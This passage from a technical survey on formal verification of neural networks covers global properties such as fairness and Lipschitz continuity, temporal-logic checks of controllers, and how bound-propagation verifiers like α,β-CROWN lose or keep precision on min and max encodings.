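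Dependency fairness, the rule that opened this section, may need more than two copies of the network. If the sensitive attribute has $A$ possible values, the generator turns one person's data into $A$ versions, one for each value from 1 to $A$. It sets the attribute with an affine map that multiplies the old value by zero and adds the new one. The test network checks that the same class has the highest score in all $A$ outputs.

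| Specification | Free variables | Generated inputs | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, as printed | $2n$ | Two inputs, one coordinate sorted | 2 |
| Monotonicity, other inputs shared | $n + 1$ | Two inputs, one coordinate sorted | 2 |
| Limited change in scores | $2n$ | An input and a shifted version | 2 |
| Extra class | $2n$ | An input and a shifted version | 2 |
| Lipschitz continuity | $2n$ | Any two inputs | 2 |
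| Dependency fairness | $n$ | One input with $A$ attribute values | $A$ |

Checking Lipschitz continuity for an ACAS Xu network means searching the whole input domain, with ten free variables and two copies of the network that have 600 ReLUs in total.

Boetius and Leue ran no experiments. They note that the 2017 Reluplex paper found global robustness infeasible to verify, but they were encouraged by later specialised methods, including Urban and colleagues' fairness certification (2020) and Wang, Huang and Zhu's encoding of two linked network copies for global robustness (2022). They suggest that trained networks may use far fewer combinations of ReLU states than are theoretically possible.

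### Experiments with confidence thresholds

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) applies self-composition to networks trained on real data. It requires two close inputs to get the same class only when the network's confidence in the first, defined as the highest softmax probability, exceeds a threshold $\kappa$. This lets a classifier change its answer where it is unsure. The paper's fairness rule is the same, except that the two inputs have different sensitive attributes and nearly equal values for everything else.

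With two classes, this rule fits Boetius and Leue's form exactly. Softmax gives a confidence above 0.75 precisely when the two scores differ by more than $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Let $d$ and $d'$ be the first class's score minus the second's, for the first and second input. A satisfaction function is then

$$\max\bigl(\ln 3 - |d|,\ \min(d, d'),\ \min(-d, -d')\bigr).$$

For $d = 2$ and $d' = -0.5$, the network classifies the first input with 88 per cent confidence and puts the second in the other class, so the value is −0.5. For $d = 0.6$ and the same $d'$, the classes still differ, but the confidence is only about 65 per cent, so the value is about 0.5 and the rule allows this pair of outputs.

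Athavale and colleagues instead wrote the two copies of the network as constraints for Marabou, with a separate query for each class. They approximated softmax using a maximum and a curve of 35 straight segments. Their four networks had up to 50 neurons and predicted credit risk, income, bar exam success, and reoffending. The reoffending data came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American judges and parole officers use. Larger networks were no more accurate on these datasets.

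The robustness queries produced proofs for the income, bar exam and reoffending networks at confidence thresholds above 0.5, each in 50 seconds or less. The credit network had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of thresholds, found the 0.75 threshold in 45 seconds.

The credit result may be weaker than it looks. Athavale and colleagues conclude that the network is robust for all input distances once its confidence is at least 0.75. Taken literally, this means that any input with confidence above 0.75 must have the same class as every other input. But the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses both classes, so no input can have confidence above 0.75. The result would then hold only because no input meets its condition, which Athavale and colleagues warn can happen for networks with low confidence.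 Using Marabou to search for an input above the threshold would show whether it happened here.

The fairness results varied more:

| Network | Sensitive attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | Gender | 0.5 | Proof | 10 seconds |
| Credit risk | Age | 0.5 | Proof | 11 seconds |
| Reoffending | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 seconds |
| Reoffending | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 seconds |
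| Reoffending | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 seconds |
| Reoffending | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proof | 171 minutes |

A network with two classes always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so the proofs for credit risk cover every applicant except those whose two classes tie exactly. This is a surprisingly strong result for a trained network, because if any of the other inputs varies continuously, even a slight influence of age would normally change the class of somebody close enough to the boundary.

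The reoffending network has three classes, so the softmax approximation's error in the confidence can be about 0.171. To check the effect of this error, Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on the counterexample for ethnicity and got a confidence of 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and provably fair above 0.999, but whether it is fair between those values is unknown.

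The error grows with the number of classes. Apart from a small term for the straight segments, it is at most

$$\frac{n - 2}{(\sqrt{n - 1} + 1)^2}$$

for $n$ classes, which is 0.33 for five classes and 0.5 for ten. The soundness proof also requires the approximated confidence to exceed 0.5. With ten classes, only a real confidence above 1 could guarantee that, so the method can prove nothing. Athavale and colleagues put its practical limit at two to five outputs.

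The earlier fairness verifiers CertiFair (2022) and Fairify (2023) do not use confidence. They divide the inputs by categorical features and compare only inputs in the same part. Athavale and colleagues point out that this forbids any two inputs in the same part from getting different classes, which is too strict for robustness, so both tools address only fairness.

### Specialised verifiers for global robustness

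Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, search for a threshold instead of testing a given one. Their tool, VHAGaR, computes lower and upper bounds on the "minimal globally robust bound", which extends local robustness to guarantee when a classifier's decision can't change. The bounds are valid whenever the user stops the tool. With a three-hour limit, the average gap between them was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an existing global robustness verifier, and VHAGaR was 130.6 times faster. The remaining gap means that many exact thresholds were still unknown after three hours.

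*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies branch and bound to properties that compare several runs and uses global robustness as its test case.

### Requirements that unfold over time

A controller is a network that runs repeatedly. Its input is the state of a system, such as a car's position and speed, and its output is an action that affects the next state. An engineer therefore can't generate all the inputs in advance, but can still connect copies of the controller in a chain and put a test network at the end.

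*A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) does this for signal temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "reach the target between steps 75 and 100 and never enter the danger zone". Its construction, STL2NN, turns a formula into a ReLU network that takes the states at all time steps as input. Atoms become affine units, and, as for a single output, "and" becomes a minimum and "or" a maximum. "Always" is an "and" over time steps, so it becomes a minimum, and "eventually" is an "or" over time steps, so it becomes a maximum.

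Suppose a state must reach at least 4 at some step from 1 to 3 and never exceed 6. If the states at steps 0 to 3 are 2, 3, 5 and 5.5, "eventually" gives $\max(-1, 1, 1.5) = 1.5$ and "always" gives $\min(4, 3, 1, 0.5) = 0.5$. The result is the smaller of the two, 0.5.

"Until" combines both operations. For each step at which B might first hold in "A until B", the network computes the minimum of B's value at that step and A's values at all earlier steps. It then returns the largest of these minima.

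Hashemi and colleagues build each minimum from four ReLUs in one layer:

$$\min(a, b) = \tfrac12\bigl([a + b]^+ - [-a - b]^+ - [a - b]^+ - [b - a]^+\bigr).$$

The first two terms give $a + b$ and the last two subtract $|a - b|$. This version uses more ReLUs than those in the earlier section, but it needs no connection around the ReLUs and no bound calculated in advance. Arranging the operations as a knockout tournament keeps the depth logarithmic in the number of time steps and linear in the size of the formula.

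The test network's output always has the same sign as the formula's value. Hashemi and colleagues ask the verifier for a value strictly above zero, so they don't have to decide what zero means when a formula contains strict inequalities.

The states are calculated by a combined network that connects copies of the controller with copies of a plant model, a network that predicts the system's next state. Each stage also passes all earlier states along unchanged, because the test network needs them at the end. The combined network therefore gets wider with every time step, and is called a trapezium network.

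The range of the final output was then calculated with two methods. The exact method follows the set of possible values through every on/off combination of the ReLUs that can occur. The approximate method is faster because it encloses that set in a simpler one, but its result may be inconclusive.

| System | Time steps | Layers for states and for the test | Exact lower bound | Approximate lower bound |
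|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables, reach a region and avoid two others | 100 | 900 and 15 | 0.0150 (1,167 s) | −0.0319 (35 s) |
| Three state variables, same kind of task | 50 | 400 and 14 | 0.0058 (1,903 s) | −0.0308 (43 s) |
| Car keeping a safe distance | 53 | 265 and 9 | 15.9 (260 s) | 11.7 (24 s) |

All three controllers satisfied their requirements, but the approximate method proved this only for the last one, where the exact minimum was far larger than the looseness of the bounds.

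Longer formulas took much more time. With a controller and a plant model of only eight hidden neurons each, it took 78 seconds to prove that an object visits two regions in order, 1,955 seconds for three regions and 2,369 seconds for four. When Hashemi and colleagues moved the last time window by one step, they found with the exact method that some starting points violate the formula. In another experiment, they had to divide the starting region into 25 parts to prove a 60-step requirement. Each part took between 6 and 3,199 seconds, and the total was 4.3 hours.

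For networks with smooth activations instead of ReLUs, the method uses a bound on how fast the final output can change. If the output is at least $\rho_2$ at every corner of a box and changes by less than $\rho_1$ per unit of distance, the output stays positive throughout the box when its diagonal is shorter than $\rho_2 / \rho_1$. Otherwise the method splits the box. The method took 90 seconds on a small example, but a 20-step quadrotor task needed 64 boxes, most of which took about 40 minutes each.

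The plant models in the table's three tasks were networks trained on at least a million simulated state changes, so the proofs apply to these learned models. If a model predicts the car's next position slightly wrong, the error can grow over 50 steps, and the second task's minimum of 0.0058 leaves very little room for that error.

STL2NN doesn't seem to have a direct successor, but verifiers for ordinary networks now handle many control problems. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) rewrites logical formulas as a single condition $f(x) > 0$ over a box, which α,β-CROWN can check. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to state several standard control problems for the same tool.

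One of these problems is verifying a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number that must fall at every step until the system settles. The check evaluates this function at a state and the next one, so it needs two copies of the function however long the system runs. This avoids the hundreds of layers in the trapezium network, but someone must first find a suitable function. The check also shows only that the system settles, not that it reaches a target between steps 75 and 100.

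## How does a verifier bound the combined network, and where is precision lost?

To prove a property, a verifier needs a lower bound of zero or more on the combined network's single output. Boetius and colleagues point out that a verifier can generally treat the satisfaction function as part of the network, so the rules for bounding ordinary layers also apply to it. But the lower bound these rules give is often below the exact minimum, and two test networks that compute the same satisfaction function can get very different bounds.

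### Merging the atoms with the last layer

An atom is an affine function of the outputs, and most networks end in an affine layer, so the verifier can merge the two into one layer before calculating bounds. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) notes that this works for most properties studied in earlier research.

Suppose a hidden neuron $h$ lies between 0 and 1, the outputs are $y_1 = 2h + 0.5$ and $y_2 = h$, and the atom is $y_1 \ge y_2$. If the verifier bounds the outputs separately, $y_1$ is at least 0.5 and $y_2$ is at most 1, so its lower bound on $y_1 - y_2$ is −0.5. If it merges the layers first, the difference simplifies to $h + 0.5$, which is at least 0.5, so the verifier proves the atom.

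For interval arithmetic, we can calculate the gain from merging the layers. Let hidden neuron $j$ lie within $r_j$ of the middle of its range, and let its weights in the two outputs be $w_j$ and $v_j$. If the verifier bounds the outputs separately, the lower bound on their difference is $\sum_j (|w_j| + |v_j|)\, r_j$ below the value at the midpoints. If it merges the layers first, the bound is only $\sum_j |w_j - v_j|\, r_j$ below that value. The second sum is never larger, and it is much smaller when the neurons have similar weights in both outputs.

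Merging stops at the first minimum or maximum. Interval arithmetic has a simple rule for both. Neither operation ever decreases when one of its arguments grows, so the lower bound on a minimum is the minimum of the lower bounds, and likewise for a maximum. This rule treats "and" and "or" very differently, because

$$\min_x \min_i f_i(x) = \min_i \min_x f_i(x), \qquad \min_x \max_i f_i(x) \ge \max_i \min_x f_i(x).$$

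Bounding the atoms one at a time loses no precision for an "and", but it can lose a lot for an "or", because different atoms may hold in different parts of the box.

### Carrying lines instead of ranges

Interval arithmetic passes a range from each node to the next. Linear bound propagation looks for an affine function of the inputs that never exceeds the output. The most common version starts at the output and works backwards. At an affine layer it substitutes the layer's formula, which is exact. At a ReLU it substitutes a straight line on one side of the ReLU. If the ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the two lines are

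$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line is the chord that joins the ReLU's values at $l$ and $u$. The lower line goes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 is valid. For a lower bound on the output, the algorithm uses the lower line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and the chord if it is negative. If a ReLU's input can't change sign, its output is exactly $z$ or 0, so it needs no relaxation.

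The linear bound is exact on the two-neuron network from the first section, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) + 0.5$ with $x$ between 0 and 2. The first ReLU is always on and equals $x$. The second has a negative coefficient and an input between −1 and 1, so the algorithm replaces it with the chord $x/2$. The output is therefore at least $x - x/2 + 0.5 = x/2 + 0.5$, which is never below the true minimum of 0.5. This bound needs no split, whereas interval arithmetic gave −0.5 and needed one. The linear bound is also exact on Bunel and colleagues' toy example, where the two chords add up to 4 and the bound on $y + 5$ is 1 instead of −3.

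Researchers used to derive such bounds by hand for each type of network. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) automated the process for any computational graph in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. Their library, auto_LiRPA, is the basis of α,β-CROWN. It has a bounding rule for each kind of operation. It visits a node only after all the nodes that use its result, and adds up the coefficients that come back from them. In the formula $[a - b]^+ + b$ for a maximum, for example, $b$ affects the result by two routes, and its two coefficients partly cancel, which interval arithmetic can't take into account.

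The relaxation requires the range $[l, u]$ of every ReLU's input. Running the backward algorithm separately for each neuron gives good ranges but is slow. Interval arithmetic is faster, but it can make a ReLU in the test network look undecided when it is not. For example, if $a = h + 0.5$ and $b = h$ with $h$ between 0 and 1, then $a - b$ is always 0.5, so a ReLU applied to $a - b$ is always on. Interval arithmetic uses only the separate ranges of $a$ and $b$, which place $a - b$ between −0.5 and 1.5, so the verifier relaxes a ReLU that it could have kept exact.

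Linear bounds help more on some networks than on others. Xu, Shi and colleagues verified text classifiers against replacing words with synonyms. For a normally trained transformer with 82.0 per cent test accuracy and one replaced word, they proved that the answer stayed correct on 0.6 per cent of test sentences using interval arithmetic, 60.6 per cent using linear bounds calculated in the forward direction, and 65.0 per cent after adding a backward pass. For an LSTM, an older type of text model, none of the three methods verified more than 1 per cent.

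The same paper gives a reason to bound one final number instead of many intermediate ones. Earlier methods for training robust classifiers bounded the correct class's lead over each other class, then put these bounds into the loss function. Xu, Shi and colleagues attach the loss function to the graph and bound its value directly, which they call loss fusion. They prove that this bound is at least as tight, provided that both methods use the same ranges for the leads. Loss fusion also takes less computation, since the amount no longer grows with the number of classes. For one image classifier, an epoch of training took 56 seconds instead of 133. But the proof is for a sum of exponentials and doesn't extend to every function. Bounding the final number directly can give a tighter bound for an "or" but a looser one for an "and".

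### An "or" needs the right slope

Let $y_1 = x$ and $y_2 = -x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, and require at least one output to be non-negative. The satisfaction function is $\max(y_1, y_2) = |x|$, so its true minimum is 0 and the property holds. Each output can be as low as −1, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1 on the maximum.

Now write the maximum as $[y_1 - y_2]^+ + y_2$ and replace the ReLU with its lower line. The result is

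$$\alpha (y_1 - y_2) + y_2 = \alpha y_1 + (1 - \alpha) y_2 = (2\alpha - 1)\,x.$$

With slope 0 the expression is $-x$, and with slope 1 it is $x$, so both slopes give a bound of −1. With slope ½ it is zero for every $x$, and the bound is exact.

A maximum is never smaller than a weighted average of its arguments, and the slope $\alpha$ sets the weights. A chain of two-way maxima extends this to any number of atoms. For the ACAS Xu rule that clear of conflict must not be the worst option, the verifier looks for non-negative weights $\lambda_2, \dots, \lambda_5$ that add up to 1 and keep $\sum_i \lambda_i (y_i - y_1)$ non-negative throughout the box. If the atoms were affine functions of the input, the best weights would give the exact minimum of the maximum over the box, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. Real networks are not affine, so different parts of the box may need different weights.

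A fixed rule that sets every slope to 0 or 1 would fail to find the proof in the example. Xu, Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the slopes by gradient steps, which is safe because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. Before this, most complete verifiers used linear programming, a slower general method for optimising under linear constraints. With the same ranges for the ReLU inputs, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. Adjusting the slopes can also tighten those ranges, which are fixed in the linear program, and so can give a better bound.

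*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* reports that when a user enters an "or" as a logical formula, α,β-CROWN bounds all the atoms in parallel and accepts a box as soon as one atom's lower bound is positive. For the outputs $x + 0.1$ and $-x + 0.1$, both lower bounds are −0.9, so the tool has to split the box. After a split at zero, each half has one atom with a lower bound of 0.1. A test network with slope ½ gives a lower bound of 0.1 for the whole box without a split.

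### An "and" can suffer from its encoding

Suppose a property requires $a = 1 + x_1$ and $b = 1 + x_2$ to be non-negative, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are between −1 and 1. Both $a$ and $b$ have a lower bound of 0, so bounding them separately proves the property. Interval arithmetic through a minimum unit also proves it.

Now write the minimum as $a - [a - b]^+$. The ReLU has a negative coefficient, so the verifier must use the chord. Its input lies between −2 and 2, which makes the chord $(a - b)/2 + 1$, and the bound becomes

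$$\min(a, b) \;\ge\; a - \frac{a - b}{2} - 1 = \frac{a + b}{2} - 1.$$

At $a = b = 0$, the right-hand side is −1, so there is no proof. Optimizing slopes can't help, because the chord's slope is fixed. Writing the minimum as $b - [b - a]^+$ gives the same bound, and so does the four-ReLU formula that Hashemi and colleagues use for temporal logic.

The interval rule relies on the fact that a minimum never decreases when $a$ grows. The verifier loses precision on $a - [a - b]^+$ because $a$ appears twice, once with a plus sign and once inside a term with a minus sign. When $a$ changes, the changes in the two terms offset each other, but the verifier can no longer use this fact once it has replaced the ReLU with a line.

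Even a single minimum unit doesn't guarantee a tight bound, because the bound depends on how the tool relaxes that unit. For $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 2, the best possible relaxation has two lower planes, the constant 0 and $a + b - 2$. The ReLU formula gives exactly their average. Bunel and colleagues describe the rule used by Planet, a 2017 verifier, which is $\max_i x_i \le \sum_i (x_i - l_i) + \max_i l_i$, where $l_i$ is the lower bound of $x_i$. Applied to $-\max(-a, -b)$, this rule alone gives the second plane and a bound of −2. It gives 0 only when combined with the simple interval bound.

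| Method | "Or": $\max(x, -x)$ | "And": $\min(1 + x_1, 1 + x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Separate atoms, or intervals through a max or min unit | −1 | 0 |
| Intervals through the ReLU formula | −1 | −2 |
| Linear bounds through the ReLU formula, best slope | 0 | −1 |

These results favour formulas with the "and" on the outside and the "or" on the inside. The verifier can then bound each part of the "and" separately without losing precision, and find good weights for each "or". α,β-CROWN rewrites mixed formulas into this form, called conjunctive normal form. Boetius and Leue's max-min template has the "or" on the outside.

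Some properties have a short version in the better order. The earlier function for "clear of conflict or weak left must have the lowest score" is one of them, since

$$\min(y_3, y_4, y_5) - \min(y_1, y_2) = \min_{i \in \{3,4,5\}}\ \max_{j \in \{1,2\}}\ (y_i - y_j).$$

This is an "and" of three conditions, each an "or" of two atoms, so the verifier has to bound three outputs and choose one weight for each. For other formulas, the rewriting can create exponentially many parts, as can rewriting into disjunctive normal form.

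### Splitting the inputs or the ReLUs

If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem. α,β-CROWN can halve the widest side of the input box, but it often does better by splitting the variable with the largest product of width and coefficient in the linear bound, because the bound loses the most precision through that variable.

Input splitting doesn't let the verifier prove the "and" example. Suppose $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and $w$ in a small box. The ReLU formula gives the bound $(a + b)/2 - w/2$, which is $-w/2$ at the corner $a = b = 0$ and so stays below zero however small the box gets. If $a$ and $b$ were each larger by some margin $m$, the verifier could stop splitting at $w = 2m$.

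Splitting on the ReLU in the test network completes the proof in two cases. The formula reduces to $b$ if the ReLU is on and to $a$ if it is off, and both are at least 0. Planet can split similarly on a max-pooling unit, with a separate case for each input that could be the largest.

For the "or" example, a ReLU split alone isn't enough. If the ReLU is on, the function is $x$, which has a lower bound of −1 over the whole box. The verifier also has to use the condition $2x \ge 0$, which holds wherever the ReLU is on, and it can do so by subtracting $\beta \cdot 2x$ from the function for some $\beta \ge 0$. Where the condition holds, the subtraction can't raise the function, so a lower bound on $x - 2\beta x$ is also a lower bound on $x$. With $\beta = ½$, the expression is zero and the bound is exact.

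This is the idea behind β-CROWN, the bounding method that α,β-CROWN is partly named after. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the multipliers enter the bound propagation directly, so the verifier doesn't need to solve a linear program for each subproblem. It can bound thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor and adjust the slopes and multipliers together. In *Beta-CROWN* (2021), branch and bound with this method significantly outperformed verifiers that solve a single linear program.

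Without the multipliers or some other check, splitting on ReLUs can fail to settle a true property. In the two-neuron network, now with $x$ running from −1 to 2, one of the four cases has the first ReLU off and the second on. This leaves the function $1.5 - x$, with a lower bound of −0.5. Both ReLUs are fixed, so the verifier can't split further. But no input belongs to this case, since it would need $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 1$. Xu, Zhang and colleagues identified this gap in the usual completeness argument and close it by calling a linear programming solver, only when necessary, to detect impossible cases. Their verifier was still about 30 times faster than a basic version that used linear programs throughout, and up to three times faster than the best complete verifiers of the time.

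Tighter bounds take longer to compute for each subproblem, but the extra time can be worthwhile. In Bunel and colleagues' comparison on 20 ACAS Xu properties, their best method took 1.81 seconds per subproblem, compared with about 0.0015 seconds for Planet, but solved more properties because it needed far fewer subproblems. Much of the benefit came from recalculating the range of every ReLU input after each split.

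On large networks, that recalculation is too slow, so verifiers usually keep the ranges they computed at the start. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) gives a faster way to update them. Suppose propagation has shown that the output is at least $0.5x - 0.3$ for $x$ between 0 and 2. The property then holds for every $x$ from 0.6 upwards, so the verifier can shrink the box to $x$ between 0 and 0.6. The conditions from ReLU splits can shrink the box in the same way. The verifier then re-evaluates its stored linear bounds over the smaller box. For one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full recalculation.

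A second, more precise version of the method keeps the exact region instead of enclosing it in a box. It was more than 880 times faster than a leading linear programming solver limited to ten iterations, with similar accuracy. Clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96 per cent, and it is part of the α,β-CROWN version that won the 2025 competition. These results are for complete verification problems, so they don't separate the precision lost in a test network from that lost in the network under test. But the method tightens ranges at any layer, including those the test network adds.

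### When the minimum is exactly zero

For monotonicity and Lipschitz continuity, the satisfaction function is zero whenever the two inputs are equal, because the outputs are then equal too. Its minimum therefore cannot be positive for any network, so a proof requires a bound of exactly zero around every pair of equal inputs.

Take the network $y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1. Its output never rises, so it satisfies the monotonicity requirement. The generator sorts two free variables into $p \le q$, and the test value is

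$$\mathrm{ReLU}(q - \tfrac13) - \mathrm{ReLU}(p - \tfrac13).$$

Consider a box in which both variables lie in the same interval of width $w$, and let this interval run from $\tfrac13 - k$ to $\tfrac13 + u$. The verifier uses the chord for the second ReLU, which has slope $u/w$. The best lower line for the first has the same slope. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\frac{u}{w}(q - p) - \frac{uk}{w},$$

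which is $-uk/w$ when $p = q$. Repeated halving never puts a boundary at exactly ⅓. The point always lies a third or two thirds of the way through its interval, so the bound is always $-2w/9$. For widths of 1, ½ and ¼, that is −0.22, −0.11 and −0.056. The bound approaches zero but never reaches it, and branch and bound on the inputs runs forever.

Interval arithmetic does even worse because it treats $p$ and $q$ as unrelated, so it fails for every pair of equal intervals that extend above ⅓. After ten halvings of each variable, it leaves 683 boxes undecided, while linear bounds leave one. A trained network has many more points where a ReLU switches, so linear bounds also leave many boxes undecided.

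Splitting on the two copies' ReLUs finishes the proof in four cases:

- If both are off, the test value is 0.
- If both are on, it is $q - p$, which is at least 0 because the generator sorts the inputs. The verifier finds this bound with slope ½ for the ReLU in the generator, as in the "or" example.
- If only the ReLU for $q$ is on, the value is $q - \tfrac13$, and the condition for that ReLU to be on makes this non-negative.
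- If only the ReLU for $p$ is on, the value is $\tfrac13 - p$. The other ReLU is off, so $q - \tfrac13$ is at most 0. Adding it with a multiplier of 1 gives $q - p$ again.

The third and fourth cases need the multipliers from β-CROWN or an equivalent. All four bounds are exactly zero, so the proof has no slack. An optimiser that stops just short of the best slope will return a number slightly below zero, and a verifier that tests for "greater than zero" will reject even a bound of exactly zero.

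A small tolerance avoids both problems, but the verifier then proves a slightly weaker requirement. Control engineers need a tolerance for Lyapunov functions, whose change is zero once the system has settled. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* allows the function to increase by up to 0.000001 in its example code. If the monotonicity example allows the output to rise by 0.001, the last undecided box disappears after eight halvings of each variable.

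For Lipschitz continuity, input splitting can fail even when the limit is generous. The network $y = x$ changes at rate 1, so it satisfies a limit of $K = 2$. For two inputs $s$ and $t$, the test value is $2|s - t| - |s - t|$, where the first term comes from the inputs and the second from the outputs. If both inputs lie in the same interval of width $w$, the best linear upper bound on the second absolute value is the constant $w$. The first term is zero when $s = t$, for any $K$, so the lower bound on the test value is $-w$, which stays negative however small the interval is.

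A verifier can instead bound the network's rate of change directly. α,β-CROWN can extend a graph with nodes that calculate derivatives by the chain rule, then bound those nodes like any others. Its developers use this for Lyapunov functions in continuous time. In the example above, the derivative is 1 and the limit is 2, so the margin becomes 1 instead of 0. This check also needs one input instead of a pair.

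### Keeping the copies related

The verifier can also keep track of the difference between corresponding neurons in two copies. If one neuron's input exceeds the other's by some $d$ between $d_l$ and $d_u$, then

$$\min(d_l, 0) \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z + d) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \max(d_u, 0)$$

for every $z$. In the monotonicity example, $d = q - p$ is never negative, so the lower bound is 0 and the proof needs no splits at all.

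The benefit is also large for global robustness. Suppose a neuron's input lies between −1 and 1 in both copies, and the two inputs differ by at most 0.1. With separate ranges, the neuron's outputs could differ by as much as 1. Linear bounds partly use the relation between the inputs, which reduces this to 0.55. The rule for differences gives 0.1, which is exact.

An affine layer multiplies differences by its weights, and its constants cancel. Halving the permitted input change therefore halves this method's bound on the output change, whereas separate relaxations keep an error that depends on the size of the whole input box. The rule can be loose because it ignores $z$. If both ReLUs are off, the true difference is zero, but the rule may still give a bound of 0.1. A verifier can calculate both kinds of bounds and keep the tighter one.

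Boetius and Leue expect techniques of this kind to improve the verification of their combined networks. They mention Wang, Huang and Zhu's interleaved encoding of two copies, and ReluDiff's differential verification (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020), which was designed to compare two closely related networks. They acknowledge that their formalism doesn't remove the need for such specialised techniques.

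## When does a hand-coded encoding do better?

Boetius and Leue point out that with a test network, a general-purpose verifier can check requirements that have no special algorithm. A hand-coded encoding is less general because it states the property in a form that suits one tool or one type of property. An engineer can run one query per linear condition, add the conditions to a general-purpose solver's constraints, or write them into a specification file. For a few properties, researchers have built dedicated algorithms, such as Wang, Huang and Zhu's interleaved encoding of two network copies for global robustness.

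### Describing the violations instead

Most hand-coded encodings describe the unsafe set, because the solver searches for a counterexample. Taking the complement swaps "and" and "or", so it changes which properties are easy.

The ACAS Xu rule that "clear of conflict" must not be the worst option is an "or" of four comparisons. An output breaks the rule when all four fail, which means $y_1 > y_2$, $y_1 > y_3$, $y_1 > y_4$ and $y_1 > y_5$. The engineer adds these four inequalities to the constraints that describe the network and asks the solver for a solution. Ten-class robustness is an "and" of nine comparisons, and any one failure breaks it, so the engineer runs nine queries, one for each wrong class.

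The table counts the queries needed when each query can contain only a list of inequalities that must all hold.

| Property | Satisfaction function | Unsafe set | Queries, mechanical expansion | Queries, written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, 10 classes | Minimum of 9 | "Or" of 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Clear of conflict is not the worst | Maximum of 4 | "And" of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear of conflict or weak left is the best | Maximum of two minima of 4 | "And" of two "ors" of 4 | 16 | 3 |
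| Two runs give the same class, 10 classes | Maximum of ten minima of 18 | "And" of ten "ors" of 18 | 3.57 trillion | 90 |

In the third row, mechanical expansion pairs each of the four advisories that could score below clear of conflict with each of the four that could score below weak left. One of the 16 combinations is impossible because it requires clear of conflict and weak left to each score lower than the other. A person can see that the rule fails exactly when one of the other three advisories scores below both, so a hand-coded encoding needs three queries.

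For an "or", the list of inequalities is as tight as a test network when the solver uses linear programming. To bound a maximum from below, a linear program minimises a variable $t$ while requiring every term to be at most $t$. These constraints are also a list of inequalities, and they add no looseness beyond that from relaxing the network's ReLUs. For an "and", separate queries can give tighter bounds, because a verifier may lose precision when it relaxes a minimum. Running nine queries can mean splitting the same boxes nine times, but a tool based on bound propagation can calculate the nine lower bounds together.

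Keeping the conditions separate can also help the search. In the earlier example, $x + 0.1$ or $-x + 0.1$ must be non-negative for every $x$ between −1 and 1, so a counterexample would need $x < -0.1$ and $x > 0.1$. The clipping method of Zhou and colleagues accepts several linear constraints at once, so it can cut the box from both sides. This leaves no points and proves the property without a split. A test network allows a proof without a split only with the right slope.

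### Do two runs give the same class?

The last row of the table is the class-agreement condition from Boetius and Leue's fairness and global robustness rules. It requires some class to have the highest score in both runs. With ten classes, each class is compared with the nine others in each run, so the formula is an "or" of ten "ands", each containing 18 comparisons.

The rule is broken only if every class fails at least one of its 18 comparisons. Mechanical expansion produces one list for each way of choosing a failed comparison per class, for a total of $18^{10}$ lists, or about 3.57 trillion. The formula as printed also compares each score with itself, which raises the count to $20^{10}$, or about 10.2 trillion. The extra lists are impossible, since a score can't be lower than itself.

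A person would describe a violation as "class $i$ in one run and a different class $j$ in the other". There are $10 \times 9 = 90$ such pairs, each with a list of 18 inequalities, so the explosion comes from the mechanical expansion, not the property. With two classes, mechanical expansion gives four lists. Two are contradictory, and the other two are the ones a person would write.

The 90 lists and the original formula treat ties differently. The formula accepts the earlier outputs $(3, 3)$ and $(1, 3)$. If the lists use non-strict inequalities, ties count as wins, so the list for "class 1, then class 2" matches these outputs and the solver reports a violation. Strict inequalities avoid this but miss real disagreements. The outputs $(3, 3, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 3)$ share no highest-scoring class, but no list matches them because the first run has no outright winner.

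The test network needs no expansion. Its ten minima and one maximum take 179 two-input operations. An engineer can reduce this to 67 without changing the result by using running maxima from both ends of the list of scores to find the highest score among each class's competitors. This takes 24 operations for each of the classifier's two runs, and ten minima and nine maxima complete the calculation.

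This is a modest saving over the 90 pairs. The advantage over the trillions of lists is clear, but a competent engineer would never write those. The 90 pairs can also go into a test network, which would then compute a minimum of 90 terms, each a maximum of 18 differences. This puts the "and" on the outside, which is the easier order for bounding. A tool that mechanically converts Boetius and Leue's formula into that order would produce the 3.57 trillion lists again.

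### What specification files can express

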